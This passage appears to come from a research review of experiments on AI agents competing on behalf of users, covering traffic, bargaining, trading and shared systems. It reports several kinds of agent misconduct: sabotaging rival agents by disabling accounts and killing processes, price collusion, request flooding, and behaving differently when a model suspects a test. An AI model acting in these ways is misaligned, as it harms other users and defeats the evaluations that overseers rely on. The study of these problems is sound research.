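| 0 | 61.8 | 61.8 | – |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 |
| 20 | 96 | – | 96 |

People learned to use the road that the agents avoided. In groups with 15 agents, they took it 62% of the time in the first few rounds and 95% of the time in the last ten, which left little room for improvement. If 15 agents always take one road, the best five people can do is take the other. The agents' trips then take 80 minutes and the people's take 40, for a mean of 70.

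A simulation containing only agents would therefore have overstated the average loss on these roads. It predicts an average loss of 36 minutes a trip relative to the optimum, while groups that were three quarters agents lost an average of 11 minutes. The loss was also uneven. If each agent had been driving for a user, those users would have lost 20 minutes a trip, while people who drove themselves gained 16.5 minutes.

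The evidence has several weaknesses. The researchers prompted agents to consider how other drivers might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess one another. The human groups, the agent groups and the mixed groups played at different times. In the mixed experiment, groups with more people filled up first, and the researchers authorised some of the later sessions after seeing early results. Crowding increased with the number of agents in all eight sets of groups, which gives p = 0.004 if the sets are independent. But some sets shared recruitment periods, and counting the sets from each shared period as one observation leaves too few observations to reach the usual 5% threshold.

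### Bargaining with an agent's help

Users often keep some control over what an assistant does. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this control matters in an experiment with 243 people in groups of three. Players traded coloured chips that they valued differently, without knowing each other's values. On each turn, one player proposed a trade and the other two accepted or refused. The researchers measured a group's total gain as a share of the largest gain possible.

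Each group played three games, with a different kind of help in each:

- an adviser, which recommended a move that the player could change
- a coach, which commented on a move the player had already planned
- a delegate, which made the move itself, with no veto

All three used the same agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players decided each turn whether to use it. Groups of only these agents had reached 59.5% of the maximum in simulation, compared with 53.7% for groups of people without help in an earlier study with the same game.

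| Help available | Change from people without help (percentage points) | Players who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.6 | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 | 19% |

The remaining 21% of players preferred no help.

The simulation suggests that players gain 5.8 points by handing the game to agents. People with an adviser gained about a tenth of that. They asked for its help with 55% of their offers and sent the recommended offer unchanged 71% of the time, so only about four in ten offers were the agent's own. Players with a coach kept their original offer about 70% of the time. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the way people use an agent can prevent its skill from improving welfare.

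This explanation is plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish that the gap is real. The standard error of each change in the table is 4 points, so all three 95% intervals include the simulation's prediction of 5.8 points. The intervals for the adviser and the coach also include zero. The delegate's result is significant on its own (p = 0.03) but not after a correction for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10).

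The experiment also suggests that one person's assistant need not harm other people. Players who made all their own offers in the delegate games gained 22% more than people in the groups without help. Delegates tended to propose larger and less even trades than people do, and these left the player on the other side better off. The evidence for this spillover is weaker still, because players chose whether to delegate and the difference is not significant after correction. The result probably differs from that of the two roads because a better offer creates value for both traders, while a driver who joins a crowded road delays everyone on it.

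Each player had at most nine chances to use each kind of help. Over a longer period, people might delegate more after seeing good results, or stop after one bad trade. The instructions also left out the fact that the agent outperformed people, which a company selling such an agent would advertise.

### Trading real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents trade real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee had a $100 budget. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals for a week without consulting anyone. In the market whose results were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

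The company also ran three copies of the market in which employees didn't actually exchange any goods. One copy, like the real market, used only Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

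These figures don't measure welfare loss, because a higher price moves money from the buyer to the seller and Anthropic did not calculate an optimum. The extra deals might have raised total welfare, or Opus agents might have taken them from Haiku agents. The four markets produced 782 deals, an average of about 196, so the real market's total of 186 is no evidence that an all-Opus population trades more. A later trial could measure the loss by asking every participant what each item is worth to them and finding the allocation with the highest total value.

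Participants hardly noticed which model had represented them. They rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 is fair. Of the 28 who had a different model in each mixed market, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Satisfaction surveys may therefore fail to detect losses in real markets too.

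The trial also exposed an error that most simulations rule out by design, when one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. In a simulated market the researcher decides what each user wants, so an assistant can fail to find the right item, but the preferences it is given can't be wrong. The agents in the trial learned their users' preferences from a ten-minute interview, which leaves much more room for misunderstanding.

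Telling assistants to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale, once the analysis controlled for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. If this holds elsewhere, giving simulated users different bargaining styles may add less realism than giving their assistants the right mix of models. The participants were volunteers from one AI company trading with colleagues, so a market of strangers could produce very different results.

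### Overloaded code hosts

Public online services show what can happen when automated demand exceeds capacity, but they don't provide a controlled comparison. At GitHub, where agentic development drives much of the growth in traffic, record traffic overloaded one data centre on 17 August 2026. A bug then made some client software retry failed requests too often, which spread and prolonged the overload until engineers blocked those requests. Nine days later, a burst of events saturated a shared database, and GitHub had to slow incoming work for everyone.

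A laboratory experiment shows how agents could produce the same pattern deliberately. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth. Without another way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job.

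Smaller code hosts report damage too. SourceHut (2026) wrote in August that crawlers were causing outages, and that projects written mainly by AI used an unusual amount of computing time and were often abandoned. It banned new AI-assisted work, but said its main reasons were political and ethical. *Thank you, AI* (2026) reports that the owner of a public code server that had run since 2011 gave it up after scrapers flooded it with requests, and now relies on GitHub and GitLab.

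These accounts, like the traffic figures from GitHub and Fastly, do not measure the loss from competing assistants. The retry bug on 17 August, for example, was an ordinary software fault. In *AI load breaks GitHub*, Gergely cites a third-party tracker that put GitHub's availability at 86% and asks why other vendors did not also break. If agents alone were responsible, hosts with similar growth in agent traffic should have had similar trouble.

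A host could run a better test by applying one retry limit to all users in some weeks and a different limit in others, choosing the weeks at random, instead of dividing users into groups that share a queue. Comparing completed jobs and waiting times under the two limits would show the effect on the whole population. The host would need to leave out the first hours after each change, when work is still queued from the previous limit, and run the test for enough weeks that ordinary changes in traffic average out. Predicting the difference in advance would be a much harder test for a simulation than matching a known result.

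### Model updates

Even a successful field trial applies only to the assistants and users of one period. Later changes can alter the size of a loss, the ranking of mechanisms, or the sign of a comparison, such as the difference between users with and without assistants. A realised loss can't become negative, because no outcome is better than the optimum.

Model updates can affect the size, ranking and sign of simulated effects. The two-road experiment shows changes in size and ranking. With the tip alone, the loss relative to the optimum was 4 minutes for GPT-5.4 mini and 32 minutes for GPT-6 Luna. Adding the warning increased the loss by 30 minutes for the older model. For Luna, the mean loss was 3 minutes lower with the warning, but this difference was not consistent between runs, so the sign of the warning's effect is uncertain after the update.

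Model updates can also reduce losses. Anthropic tested a conflict based on behaviour it had seen in real use. It told each of three agents to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, agents sabotaged one another, for example by disabling accounts or killing rival processes. But 98% of the 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked the others out or the run never ended. A researcher who measured the loss with the older models would overestimate it for the newer one.

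Researchers should keep a small set of scenarios and rerun them with each new model before relying on old results. They should also rerun the old model at the same time, to catch changes unrelated to the update. Ezaki and colleagues did this about four weeks after their main experiment, and the results with the warning were stable.

### Assistants from several vendors

People use assistants from different companies, while most simulated populations run on one model. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. In an early version of one of those experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their copy of a shared project the same name.

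Mixing models helps only if they make different errors. With the warning, the average share of agents choosing the less crowded road was 4% for GPT-5.4 mini and 13% for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In an equal mix of the three, the average share would be 10% if no model's behaviour changed, and the mean travel time would be at least 60 + 160 × 0.4², or 85.6 minutes. Mixing would remove only part of the crowding because agents using all three models mostly avoid the same road. Ezaki and colleagues did not test such a population, and their results from mixed groups of people and agents show that behaviour can change when the other drivers change.

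A mix of vendors therefore mainly affects the size of a loss. It can also change the ranking of mechanisms, because a mechanism that works by making identical agents act differently helps less when the agents already differ. The mix could also change the value of rules against price-fixing, since sellers may find it easier to coordinate prices if they all run on one model. Anthropic's agents began to collude almost immediately when they could exchange private messages. When they could not, they matched one another's prices through public listings.

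### Users who learn or switch

People change their habits when assistants arrive. On the two roads, people's learning reduced the average loss and left the agents with most of the remainder. Users might also stop delegating. In a group with 15 agents, a user who did so and took the emptier road would cut an 80-minute trip to 44 minutes. If users kept leaving their agents as long as doing so shortened their trips, the number of agents would probably settle between five and ten, where the mean trip time across the whole group is within 2 minutes of the optimum.

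That correction depends on users noticing the loss, and the Project Deal participants mostly did not. Switching can also make the loss larger. Willis and colleagues simulated populations in which users copied whoever earned more. In large groups, most users ended up with selfish assistants and welfare collapsed. Learning and switching can make a loss larger or smaller, and can change whether assistants leave their users better or worse off than people without them.

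The mix of people and agents also affects how mechanisms rank. Removing the warning saves about 30 minutes a trip when every driver is a GPT-5.4 mini agent. With five agents among 20 drivers, it could save at most about a minute, because people have already balanced traffic across the roads, so a more modest mechanism might be the better choice. A mechanism also can't do much for welfare if few people choose it. Delegation had the best results in the bargaining game, but more than twice as many players wanted an adviser.

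### Models that suspect a test

A model that detects a simulation may behave differently in it than in real use. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, flagged a possible test more often than any other recent Claude model did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

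Counting how often models say they are being tested is not enough to detect evaluation awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity also largely distinguishes tests from real use, although this awareness has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

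The likely direction of the bias depends on what causes the loss. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increases when researchers remove a model's awareness of being tested and decreases when they add it. A simulation would then understate losses from sabotage, deception or cancelling other users' jobs. The direction can't be predicted in the same way for crowding on a road, where no choice is clearly the well-behaved one. An agent might hold back if it suspects a test of cooperation, or compete harder if it suspects a test of skill.

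Test awareness could also change the ranking of mechanisms. Suppose assistants take more than their share in 20% of real cases but in only 2% of simulated ones, because they suspect they are being tested. A mechanism that prevents this would look almost useless in the simulation, and a cheaper one that only improves timing might rank above it. Nobody has yet measured this effect on welfare in a population of competing assistants. A researcher could start by running two versions of the same scenario. One would contain obvious signs of a test, such as invented company names and round numbers, and the other would be rebuilt from the records of a real service. If the loss or the ranking differs between them, the version closer to the real service deserves more weight, although a capable model may recognise that version as a test too.
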